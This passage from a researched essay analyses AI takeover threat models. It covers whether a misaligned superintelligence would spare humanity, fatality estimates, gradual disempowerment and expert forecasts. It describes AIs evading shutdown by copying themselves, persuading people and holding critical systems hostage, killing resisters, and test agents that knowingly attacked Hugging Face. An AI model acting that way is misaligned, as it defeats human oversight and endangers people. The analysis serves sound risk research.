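If the AI can easily supply the energy, sparing people would mainly take time, because the AI would have to slow its expansion while it built shelters or moved its factories away from the Earth. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) guesses that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He also thinks the AI could preserve the Earth itself with a delay of less than three years.

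Waiting costs something because the universe is expanding faster and faster. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that nothing leaving the Earth now, even at the speed of light, could ever reach a galaxy that is already more than 16.5 billion light years away. Relative to the galaxies, this boundary moves inwards by one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of the reachable universe that is lost each year is:

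3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000

This is close to Ord's figure in *The Precipice*, an annual loss of "about one part in five billion". The EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* suggests an even slower loss. The universe has existed for about ten billion years, so one wouldn't expect its resources to decay by much more than one part in ten billion a year. All these figures depend on current cosmology. Ord warns that if the universe's expansion is not accelerating, the limits would need to be recalculated.

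On Ord's figure, a month's delay loses a twelfth of one part in five billion, or about 1.7 × 10^-11. Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth corresponds to delays of five years to about two days. The table compares this patient AI with one that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, and with one that has a rival.

| Delay | Patient AI with no rival | AI that discounts at 10% a year | AI with an equal rival |
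|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.1 × 10^-12 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10^-11 | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 1 year | 2 × 10^-10 | 9% | 33% |
| 3 years | 6 × 10^-10 | 25% | 78% |

The impatient AI values a result a year away only 1/1.1 as much as the same result now. With a month's delay, it therefore loses 1 − 1.1^(−1/12), or about 0.8 per cent, of everything it hopes to achieve. This is nearly 500 million times the patient AI's loss, and a faint preference for keeping people alive would no longer be enough to outweigh it.

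Much milder impatience could also matter. Greenblatt treats an AI as impatient if a month's delay reduces the value it gets by much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of about 0.0012 per cent a year reaches that level, though an AI with this rate would still give results 50,000 years away more than half the weight of immediate ones. But Greenblatt adds that impatience generally makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would gain less from a conquest that took years and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

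Competition has a similar effect, even on perfectly patient AIs. In the last column of the table, two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every year and eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one stops for a year to protect people, its rival becomes twice its size. The first AI's share then falls from a half to a third, which is a third less than it would have had. Hardly any resources are lost overall, because most of what the first AI gives up goes to its rival.

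If both AIs agreed to pause for a year, neither would lose any of its share. So competition is dangerous to people mainly when AIs can't reach or enforce such an agreement. A commenter on Soares's essay expects superintelligences to be good at making agreements but sees no reason why they would include people, so they might divide up the Sun and the planets peacefully and give humanity nothing.

### Whether an AI would want to spare people

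Even a slight wish to keep people alive, then, would outweigh what a patient AI without rivals would give up to do so. Yudkowsky says much the same in a follow-up to his essay. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, he explains, but "if he wanted to" is "doing almost all of the work". A commenter pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in the example. But Arnault chose those charities himself, and his generosity to them does not help anyone else who asks. A better objection, from another commenter, is that humanity would be asking to keep something it already had rather than asking for a gift.

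Christiano suggests several reasons an AI could come to care slightly about people. They would have created and taught it, and it would have dealt with them throughout its early history. Its preferences would probably be a messy collection rather than a single goal, so some might well concern people. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that rules this out, and says he could understand someone estimating the chance that an AI would care slightly at 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

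Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving AI safe goals. When Christiano pressed him, Soares agreed that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expects it to build the version it likes best and discard the original humans. People who care about nature might do something similar by redesigning wild animals so that the animals no longer suffer. Soares would count replacing humanity with an improved copy as killing everyone.

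Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a wider public in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarised part of it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The second part of the book tells a story in which this happens, though *Resources for Part II* explains that it isn't a prediction. The book also addresses common hopes, such as that humans would remain useful as trading partners or that the AI would leave them alone because the universe is so large. The online supplement *Resources for Chapter 5* bases many of its further answers on the claims that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem an AI might have, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

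Yudkowsky and Soares apply both claims to horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* The number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. A few remained useful, and others survived because some people loved them. An 80 per cent fall in the human population would leave about 1.6 billion people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to do worse than horses, because a superintelligence could make better use of the matter and energy in a human body and would probably not be fond of people.

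*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* responds to Christiano's argument. It argues that an AI could behave kindly 95 per cent of the time for many reasons, most of which would not lead it to set aside resources for people once it had control. Such an AI therefore need not be 95 per cent kind, or even slightly kind in a way that would make it do so. This is a fair objection to relying on good behaviour alone, but it does not show that kindness would be absent, and Christiano's argument requires only a very small amount.

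People disagree about the evidence from present-day AI systems. In 2023, a commenter asked Soares why language models that seemed to care about people should not count against his view. Soares replied that a model can learn to predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. The commenter objected that developers train these models to favour some answers over others, which could give them real preferences. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 recognised that they were acting unethically and carried on, which supports Soares's distinction between understanding human values and acting on them. But those agents were trying to pass a test, and their behaviour is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence with nothing to fear would use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive.

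Greenblatt's critics also dispute what "caring a little" means. One of them supposes that preserving the Earth would mean giving up one galaxy in a billion, which is a tiny fraction but still a hundred billion stars. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI with a slight liking for people might always find a better use for the galaxy. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources, however large they turned out to be. He thinks many humans care in this way, since few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy.

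This reply describes the kind of caring that would save people but not how often AIs would have it. An AI that judged the future only by adding up the value of every galaxy would spare existing people only if it valued them more than whatever else it could do with at least one galaxy. An AI that also had rules about how to treat others might spare people without making that comparison. The dispute is mostly about what kind of mind training produces, and neither side can yet test its answer on a superintelligence.

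Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, find a similar pattern in public debate. They used language models to analyse Lex Fridman podcast interviews containing 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. The speakers' disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. They rarely disagreed about present facts.

An AI might also spare people because someone else would reward it for doing so. It could later meet an alien civilisation willing to trade for living humans. More speculatively, it might behave well because it expects that distant civilisations it could never contact would then treat its interests well, which philosophers call acausal trade. Soares has written that one version of this idea looks like "mumbojumbo" to him. Other sceptics point out that aliens might want different things, and that an AI could store scans of human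 brains and revive them only if aliens offered to trade for them. Nobody has evidence about what such civilisations would want, or whether they exist.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt has tried to quantify these arguments. He estimates a 25 per cent chance that misaligned AIs would cause human extinction after taking effectively all power. Averaged over all outcomes of such a takeover, he expects about 50 per cent of people to die, or about 4.1 billion of the 8.2 billion alive. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

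His definitions are broad. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains to make them approve of it, but not if it copies their minds into a computer and they would accept this after thinking it over. He defines extinction as takeover leading to every human dying within 300 years. The estimate combines three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Greenblatt's other figures |
|---|---|---|
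| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; 30% expected deaths |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% expected deaths, on the same condition |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. If they are independent, the combined chance is about 22 per cent, so the method of combining them makes little difference.

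Extinction contributes 25 percentage points to the expected share of people killed. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 points and brings the total to 51 per cent. He doesn't explain the 35 per cent, but a similar figure can be derived from his other estimates. Leaving out extinction, they imply that expansion kills about 17 per cent of people on average, the takeover 21 per cent and active malice 4 per cent. If these causes are independent, 0.83 × 0.79 × 0.96, or 63 per cent, of people survive all three and 37 per cent die.

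The arithmetic holds together, but nearly every input is a guess. The most important ones concern industrial expansion:

1. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive for keeping people alive, either because it cares or because it expects a reward.
2. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive is not enough, because the AI is impatient, is in a race with other AIs or simply never gets round to acting on it. He lowers this to about 15 per cent because some AIs might have a stronger motive.
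3. The chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough is then 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent. This leaves a 28 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of people.
4. He reduces the 28 per cent to about 25 because the AI might not want to expand quickly. He then puts the chance of complete extinction at 15 per cent, without explaining why it is three fifths of the larger figure.

Of the estimates behind these figures, only the loss from delay is based on physics. The chance that an AI has a motive to spare people matters most, and others would put it far lower. A reader of the version on Redwood Research's site gave at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care even a little. The reader thought that training which made an AI care about people would probably also have prevented the takeover.

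Greenblatt's figure depends heavily on trade. In a later comment, he put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at about 35 per cent. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide a sufficient reward, if the AI took such trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two motives are independent and those conditions hold, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 per cent, almost the same as his original 85. The table shows how the third step of his calculation changes with the chance of a motive if everything else stays the same.

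| Chance that the AI has a motive | Where the figure comes from | Chance that expansion kills a large share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Greenblatt's original estimate | 28% |
| 35% | Greenblatt's later estimate without trade | 70% |
| 12% | The sceptical reader | 90% |

Someone who agreed with Greenblatt about everything except trade with unknown civilisations would expect expansion to kill most people. That trade is the part of his argument with the least evidence, so his estimate is much less reassuring than it first appears.

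His estimates have also changed. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI in control would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two in three chance that it would kill everyone, which makes a 33 per cent chance of extinction. He later lowered the first figure to 20 per cent. After publishing his 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic again, giving perhaps a 35 per cent chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity and a 25 per cent chance of something like extinction. If that last figure covers expansion alone, his total would rise to about a third.

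Greenblatt does not think such changes should affect what people do, since a takeover would be terrible whether the chance is 10 or 90 per cent. Christiano says the same about the chance that billions die. Shulman partly disagrees. Most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so he thinks anyone who warns them of certain death should have good grounds.

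### Killing people in order to win

Christiano thinks that an AI is more likely to kill people to win a conflict than to kill them for their atoms. He ranks the causes of death roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AIs fight one another, and each has to grow quickly or take resources from people to avoid losing.
2. Relatively weak AIs kill people during a takeover, either to carry out threats or because they have no other reliable way to stop people from resisting.
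3. An AI wants something that conflicts with human survival. For example, it may want to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, dislike people or be too impatient to wait.
4. An AI is completely indifferent and kills people incidentally while gathering resources.

Soares's original argument concerns only the fourth cause, which Christiano considers possible but less likely than any of the others. Soares attributes their disagreement to how quickly he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead. If that happens fast enough, there will be no long struggle in which rival AIs need to take resources from people.

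Greenblatt's ranking looks different, since he thinks industrial expansion is three times as likely to cause extinction as the takeover itself. But he counts races between AIs as part of expansion, so the two rankings partly overlap. One of his commenters argues that he underestimates the risk from the takeover. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity could still be threatened by missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots to maintain its computers, it could remove all these dangers with an engineered virus. On this view, a weaker AI might be more likely to cause extinction than one powerful enough to safely ignore people.

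Greenblatt replies that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because killing people provokes resistance. The commenter objects that human coup leaders need people to govern, while an AI with robots would not. Greenblatt also thinks an AI might build up its power gradually. A massacre early on would invite a stronger response, and by the time the AI could kill everyone, it would have little to gain from doing so.

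Another commenter suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war, since machines would survive the aftermath better than people. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter accepted that the earlier estimate had been too high. Such a war would leave billions of survivors, whose fate would then depend on the winning AI's goals.

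## Takeovers that leave people alive

An AI that took control of the world might let most people live. Whether the takeover was terminal would then depend on whether people could ever regain control, what their lives were like under the AI's rule, and what it did with everything it kept for itself. These factors can vary independently. For example, people might live comfortably but never regain control, or live miserably and regain it after ten years.

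### What could make an AI's rule permanent

People would probably try to switch the AI off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons this might not work on a superintelligence. Such an AI could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems and use them as bargaining leverage. It could also send its source code to foreign governments that had little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop the AI only before it became superintelligent.

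An AI's rule might also outlast any human government, because the AI would not grow old and, with enough robots, would not need soldiers or officials who might disobey.

Still, permanence is a demanding condition. If people had a constant 0.1 per cent chance of regaining control each year, they would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years and would almost certainly do so within 10,000. For an even chance of ruling for the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable, the AI would need an annual risk of losing control below about one in 1.4 billion. Its rule is therefore likely to be permanent only if people's chances keep falling, perhaps because the AI improves its defences or because people forget how to live without it. Suppose their chance is 1 per cent a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. They then have about an 18 per cent chance of ever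 regaining control, more than half of it in the first decade.

The AI might also break down, finish its task or leave. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adds that it might lose interest in controlling people. He thinks an AI has a strong reason to control people only if its abilities fall within a range he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI could not control them, and a much stronger one would have little to fear from them and little use for their work. An AI that kept improving might therefore control people for a while and then leave them alone, especially if its goals were modest. Bales acknowledges that the zone may not exist, since any AI able to control people might already be so capable that it has no need to.

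Even if the AI eventually left people alone, it might keep what it had taken. If it ruled the Earth for 1,000 years and settled nearby stars in that time, people could later regain their freedom on Earth and still have lost most of what they might have reached in space.

### How people could lose power gradually

People might also lose power permanently without any AI trying to take it from them. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They presented the argument in 2025 in a conference paper, *Position*. It works roughly as follows:

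1. AI systems outperform human experts in one field after another. Companies replace their workers and eventually their managers, so people lose both their wages and their part in economic decisions.
2. AI systems produce more and more of the culture that people consume. In the past, a society whose ideas made its people unproductive tended to lose out to others. This limited how harmful a culture could become, but the limit disappears when machines do the work.
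3. Governments get most of their money by taxing AI profits, so they have less reason to represent citizens whose labour they no longer need. AI also gives governments more influence over what people think and do, which makes it harder for citizens to organise resistance.
4. Each change reinforces the others. People with less money have less political influence, and a government that doesn't need them is less likely to protect their income. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

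*Position* describes the resulting loss of power as global and permanent. Kulveit and colleagues do not think making each AI system do what its designers intend would be enough to prevent it. People could eventually die out, because they need substantial resources to live well and would no longer have the influence to get them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the argument, objects that power would probably end up with a few people instead of leaving human hands altogether. People who lost their wages could still own companies and computers. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. Most people might lose nearly all their influence, but it is hard to see how the dozens who ran the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs. Truthful AIs could warn them, and a group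 that small should be able to coordinate. The notes guess that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* also doubts that all humans would lose power, and suggests that aligned AI representatives would mostly solve the problem by helping people use the power they already have.

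Defenders of the hypothesis reply that AIs will mostly serve companies, states and other institutions, which may serve people less well than they seem to. Competition could also put pressure on the AIs' owners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cautious owners who supervise their AIs increase their wealth by 10 per cent a year, while owners who let their AIs act freely gain 20 per cent. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the cautious owners will hold about 7 per cent of the total after 30 years. The others will legally own the rest but may no longer decide how to use it.

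Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, questions whether the process would be so hard to reverse. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who saw what was happening might organise against it, and different countries might take different paths. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause major social conflict.

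This is a good reason not to assume that gradual disempowerment would be permanent. It is less reassuring about the later stages, when people who no longer do essential work could gain little by striking. People would have more time to respond to a gradual loss of power than to a sudden takeover, but they may never have a clear moment to resist.

### What people would keep

Bales shows that AIs can gain power without people losing it. Power can mean the ability to do things or the ability to control others. A researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich gains the first kind without taking it from anyone, and the patients gain some too. The usual argument that AIs will seek power concerns this first kind. People lose out only if AIs get it by taking things that people need, or use it to control people or reshape the world.

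Bales describes three ways this could happen. AIs might hold illegitimate power over people, which he calls domination. They might leave people unable to find food, make friends or build worthwhile lives, which he calls incapacitation. Or humanity might lose its influence over how civilisation develops, which he calls disenfranchisement.

The extreme forms of incapacitation and disenfranchisement are most likely if AIs have goals without limits. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, would have a use for everything people own, but one that only has to assess a single share purchase within the next minute would not. Bales thinks the case for expecting such goals is speculative.

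In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way. The AIs might do this because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that would survive an attack and make the Earth too dangerous to seize. People on this reserve could govern themselves and live well, but they would have almost no say in what happened elsewhere. On Bostrom's figures, the reserve would preserve only one part in 10^16 of the human life that would be possible if people also settled other star systems. It would still have room for 10^16 lives, more than a million times the present population. Somebody who mainly wanted humanity to flourish on Earth might not regard the outcome as a catastrophe.

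An AI might instead limit people's technology so that they could not threaten it. The limits could be fairly mild, like the restrictions governments already place on access to some dangerous technologies. But an AI with unlimited goals might treat even slight interference as a threat. If it also banned computers and electric power, people might live as pre-industrial farmers for as long as the ban lasted. From outside, they might look like survivors rebuilding after a collapse, but the AI would stop them whenever their technology advanced too far.

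People might also live in comfort without any power. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said he would like this.

In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger grade the possible outcomes by human well-being, starting with bare survival. The last column of the table adds each outcome's classification under Bostrom's 2002 distinction.

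| Level | What happens to people | Terminal or endurable |
|---|---|---|
| Lone wolf | At least one person survives, perhaps as a mind copied into a computer | Terminal |
| AI survivors | A group survives and may partly rebuild, for example because the AI halts or leaves the Earth | Endurable if they recover |
| No AI | A comprehensive ban prevents any AI catastrophe | No catastrophe, unless giving up AI for ever forfeits most of humanity's potential |
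| Better now | Civilisation continues in almost its present form, and AI cures diseases and ageing | No catastrophe, unless the loss of self-rule counts as one |
| Infinite good | A benevolent AI does as much good for people as possible, in ways they cannot now imagine | The same |

Turchin and Denkenberger consider the first two levels unacceptable because they would involve unimaginable suffering and probably end in extinction. They accept the other three. Their "Better now" level relies on an "AI nanny", a system that controls the world closely enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. People who could not remove such a system would have lost the final say over their future, but Turchin and Denkenberger do not rank the outcome lower for this.

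Survival could also be worse than the scale suggests. When Christiano argued that an AI might spare people because of a very faint preference, one reader replied that it might also have less welcome preferences, such as a liking for power over others. Some people might prefer death to life under such an AI.

### Whether rule by a friendly AI would be so bad

Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. But if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, people would stay off the plane without needing to know the odds. If life as an AI's pet is the best that people can hope for, it matters a great deal whether that life would be good.

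The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks a takeover would be bad however kind the AI was. He relies on Philip Pettit's theory that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. On this view, a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time. A friendly superintelligence might never interfere, or might always consult people first, but people would have no way to overthrow it if its behavior changed. Sparrow concludes that people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

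Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would show that people should not want God to exist. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God. Luck finds that each of Sparrow's reasons for thinking a friendly AI would dominate people also applies to God. Anyone who would be glad if God existed must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument. Luck concludes that people might even benefit if a benevolent AI "rightly dominated" them, giving them as much freedom as they needed but no more. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call this approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't.

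Luck's comparison shows that unchecked power is not necessarily bad, but it will not persuade someone who also wouldn't want God to exist. The comparison also depends on the ruler being good. Luck's God is perfectly good by definition, whereas people would have to build an AI with a good character and then find out whether they had succeeded. If they had failed, they could not correct the mistake. This matters particularly after an AI takeover, because a misaligned AI already differs from what its developers intended.

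Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment would be bad, but he suggests the answer depends partly on who held power before. A cruel dictator losing control to an AI is quite different from a democracy losing it.

### What the AI does with everything else

If people keep only the Earth, nearly everything else belongs to the AI. Judging impartially, Greaves does not count replacement by intelligent, feeling beings as a catastrophe in itself. She adds in a footnote that even an AI that felt nothing could avoid a catastrophe after human extinction by creating large numbers of other beings with very good lives.

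In a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano asks which AIs would be good successors, meaning AIs that humanity could reasonably hand the future to even if they did not share its goals. He draws a related distinction between whether an AI deserves moral concern, for example because it can suffer, and whether satisfying its preferences would make the universe better. He thinks the second question matters more for the long-run future. An AI that could feel pain but wanted only to make paperclips would deserve some sympathy but would be a terrible successor.

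To see how much this could affect the classification, suppose that a future under human control is worth 100, of which 1 comes from the Earth and 99 from space, and that people keep the Earth after a takeover.

| What the AI does with space | Expected value of the future | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fills it with machines that feel nothing | 1 | 99% |
| Fills it with beings whose lives are worth 80% as much as human ones | 80.2 | 20% |
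| Fills it with beings that have a 20% chance of having such lives, and otherwise feel nothing | 16.8 | 83% |

On Greaves's test, the first outcome is terminal but the second is not. The third is terminal if the threshold is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether an AI has feelings, so an actual takeover might look most like the third case. That takeover could turn out well and still have been terminal given the evidence available at the time.

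Other people value human survival and self-rule for their own sake, and think a universe full of happy machines would not make up for losing them. Greaves acknowledges that people can have a special concern for humanity as well as an impartial one, and her test can include that special concern. Someone who thinks that self-rule accounts for 60 of the 100 points would count losing it as a 60 per cent loss, even if the AI managed everything else perfectly.

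Bales adds that the answer may depend on when people ask the question. Once AIs with moral status existed and greatly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence, but that does not mean people should want to create them.

Some people would willingly hand over control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that keeping decisions from well-aligned AIs could be a grave mistake, since they might be wiser and less selfish than humans. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant supports handing over to AIs that are "smart, reflective, virtuous". Another replies that a conspiracy could manipulate even a parliament of AI models. A handover that people chose and could reverse would not be a takeover, but if it were irreversible, later generations would have no more say than if the AI had seized power.

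### When a small group of people takes control

The owners of an obedient superintelligence could use it to take over the world. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls this a misuse catastrophe. The owners might take control secretly, or use the AI to manipulate people into accepting them as leaders. They could not reliably do either with an AI that ignored their orders, so research that makes AI more obedient may reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making a human takeover easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches to alignment could avoid this tradeoff, but many current ones probably don't.

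A government might also take control. Rendall and colleagues warn that superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others, and that competition to build it first could lead countries to neglect safety. The winning country's AI might then take control itself.

Such cases are awkward for definitions that refer to humanity as a whole. By Bales's definition, humanity keeps its influence over civilisation even if a single dictator makes every decision, because the dictator is human. A reader commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* extends this reasoning to a billionaire who takes over the Earth and kills almost everyone except ideological allies. On this reasoning, the event would not be existential if the AIs still followed orders, because humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled. Few people would accept this conclusion, and Bostrom classes permanent rule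 of this kind as terminal.

The same considerations apply to a takeover by humans as to one by an AI. Human rulers may die, quarrel or change their minds, which gives everyone else a better chance of regaining power. But an AI could keep enforcing a dictator's orders after the dictator's death, or extend the dictator's life. The rest of the population might be prosperous or enslaved. Since the rulers are human, they would probably value some things that other people value, such as friendship or art, but they might also be cruel or vengeful in ways that an indifferent AI would not be.

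On Greaves's test, whether a takeover that leaves people alive is terminal or endurable depends largely on how likely the rulers or their successors are to share power, and on how good the future would be if they never did.

### How three standards classify these outcomes

The table compares seven outcomes. Under the extinction standard, only the death of every human being is terminal. The table applies the expected-value standard on the assumptions that most of the future's value lies in space and that good lives count equally whoever lives them. Under the agency standard, an outcome is terminal if people in general permanently lose the ability to set their own objectives and change course. A self-governing reserve is a borderline case under this standard because its people control their own society but nothing beyond it.

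| Outcome | Can people regain control? | What people keep | What happens to the rest | Extinction standard | Expected-value standard | Agency standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI rules for ten years and breaks down | Yes | Enough to rebuild | Mostly untouched | Not terminal | Not terminal | Not terminal |
| Reserve on Earth, lifeless machines elsewhere | Only on Earth | The Earth and local self-rule | Almost nothing of value | Not terminal | Terminal | Disputed |
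| Reserve on Earth, flourishing AIs elsewhere | Only on Earth | The Earth and local self-rule | Good lives | Not terminal | Not terminal | Disputed |
| Permanent confinement without modern technology | No | Survival | Almost nothing of value | Not terminal | Terminal | Terminal |
| Comfortable lives under a friendly AI | No | Everything except power | Good lives | Not terminal | Not terminal | Terminal |
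| Humanity dies out and flourishing AIs replace it | No | Nothing | Good lives | Terminal | Not terminal | Terminal |
| A small group uses AI to rule for ever | No, except for the rulers | Whatever the rulers allow | Whatever the rulers want | Not terminal | Depends on the rulers' values | Terminal for everyone else |

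## What forecasters say about catastrophe and extinction from AI

Many published forecasts do not distinguish terminal catastrophes from endurable ones. People who work on AI often quote a single number, p(doom), for the probability that AI causes a disaster of the worst kind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. To separate the two kinds of catastrophe, forecasters have to answer a question about each, with a stated threshold for both, and few have done so.

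### The 2008 Oxford survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an early survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. They guessed the chance that various hazards would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. A billion people was then about 15 per cent of the world's population. The table shows the median answers, and its last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of at least a billion deaths.

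| Hazard | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ a billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |

Taken literally, the first row means that an AI that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone else too. Probably few respondents believed exactly that, since the two fives are medians of rough guesses. But they evidently thought survivors were much less likely after a billion deaths from AI than after a billion deaths from nuclear war, where the same calculation leaves survivors in nine cases out of ten.

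Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some people may have meant them as zero. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total probability when a question lists the separate ways something could happen. And people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most.

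### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics over a year or two. Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute published the results in July 2023.

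It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, a threshold now common in this field, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table combines the medians for 2100 from the institute's summaries of the AI and nuclear forecasts.

| Hazard | Who answered | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
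| AI | 29 or 30 AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |

The last column is a rough estimate of how often each kind of catastrophe would end in extinction, which is the factor e in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three-stage model. By the superforecasters' figures, an AI catastrophe is almost ten times as likely to be terminal as a nuclear one, and by the experts' figures it is between three and four times as likely. Even so, by the experts' figures, three out of four AI catastrophes would leave at least 5,000 people alive.

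The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending on prevention, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear risk first.

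### Why forecasters expected fewer survivors from AI

The teams' written reasons help explain the gap. Forecasters thought a nuclear war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. For nearly everyone to die, the war would also have to cause a severe nuclear winter, and the forecasters disagreed about whether it would. Some expected one even after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that a global war would cause one.

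Many forecasters applied the same reasoning to AI. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that peoples with little or no contact with the outside world number about ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction. It argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to fear these people. Another team compared them to raccoons, which it said no AI would bother to exterminate. Forecasters also expected people to fight back, with armed forces spread across the world and under the sea.

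But AI could also kill remote people without looking for them, by removing the conditions that keep them alive. One team imagined an AI lowering atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from rusting. Another suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Rival AIs might destroy humanity while fighting one another. Forecasters who gave higher figures added that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, so it is hard to conclude from known weapons that some people would always survive.

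### How far to trust the ratio

The 18 and 25 per cent are ratios of medians, which can differ greatly from the typical forecaster's own ratio. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 4 and 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 0.9, 0.01 and 2 per cent. The medians are 4 and 0.9 per cent, so their ratio is about 23 per cent. But the forecasters' own ratios are 90, 0.25 and 10 per cent, with a median of 10. The institute's summaries do not give each forecaster's ratio.

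The experts' figures also come from different groups, because AI experts answered about AI and nuclear experts about nuclear weapons. There were only 13 nuclear experts, so the median could move noticeably if one or two changed their answers. The superforecasters' figures allow a better comparison, since largely the same group answered all four questions, and the gap between the hazards is wider among them.

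The ratio also depends on the date. The table gives the same calculation for the tournament's three deadlines.
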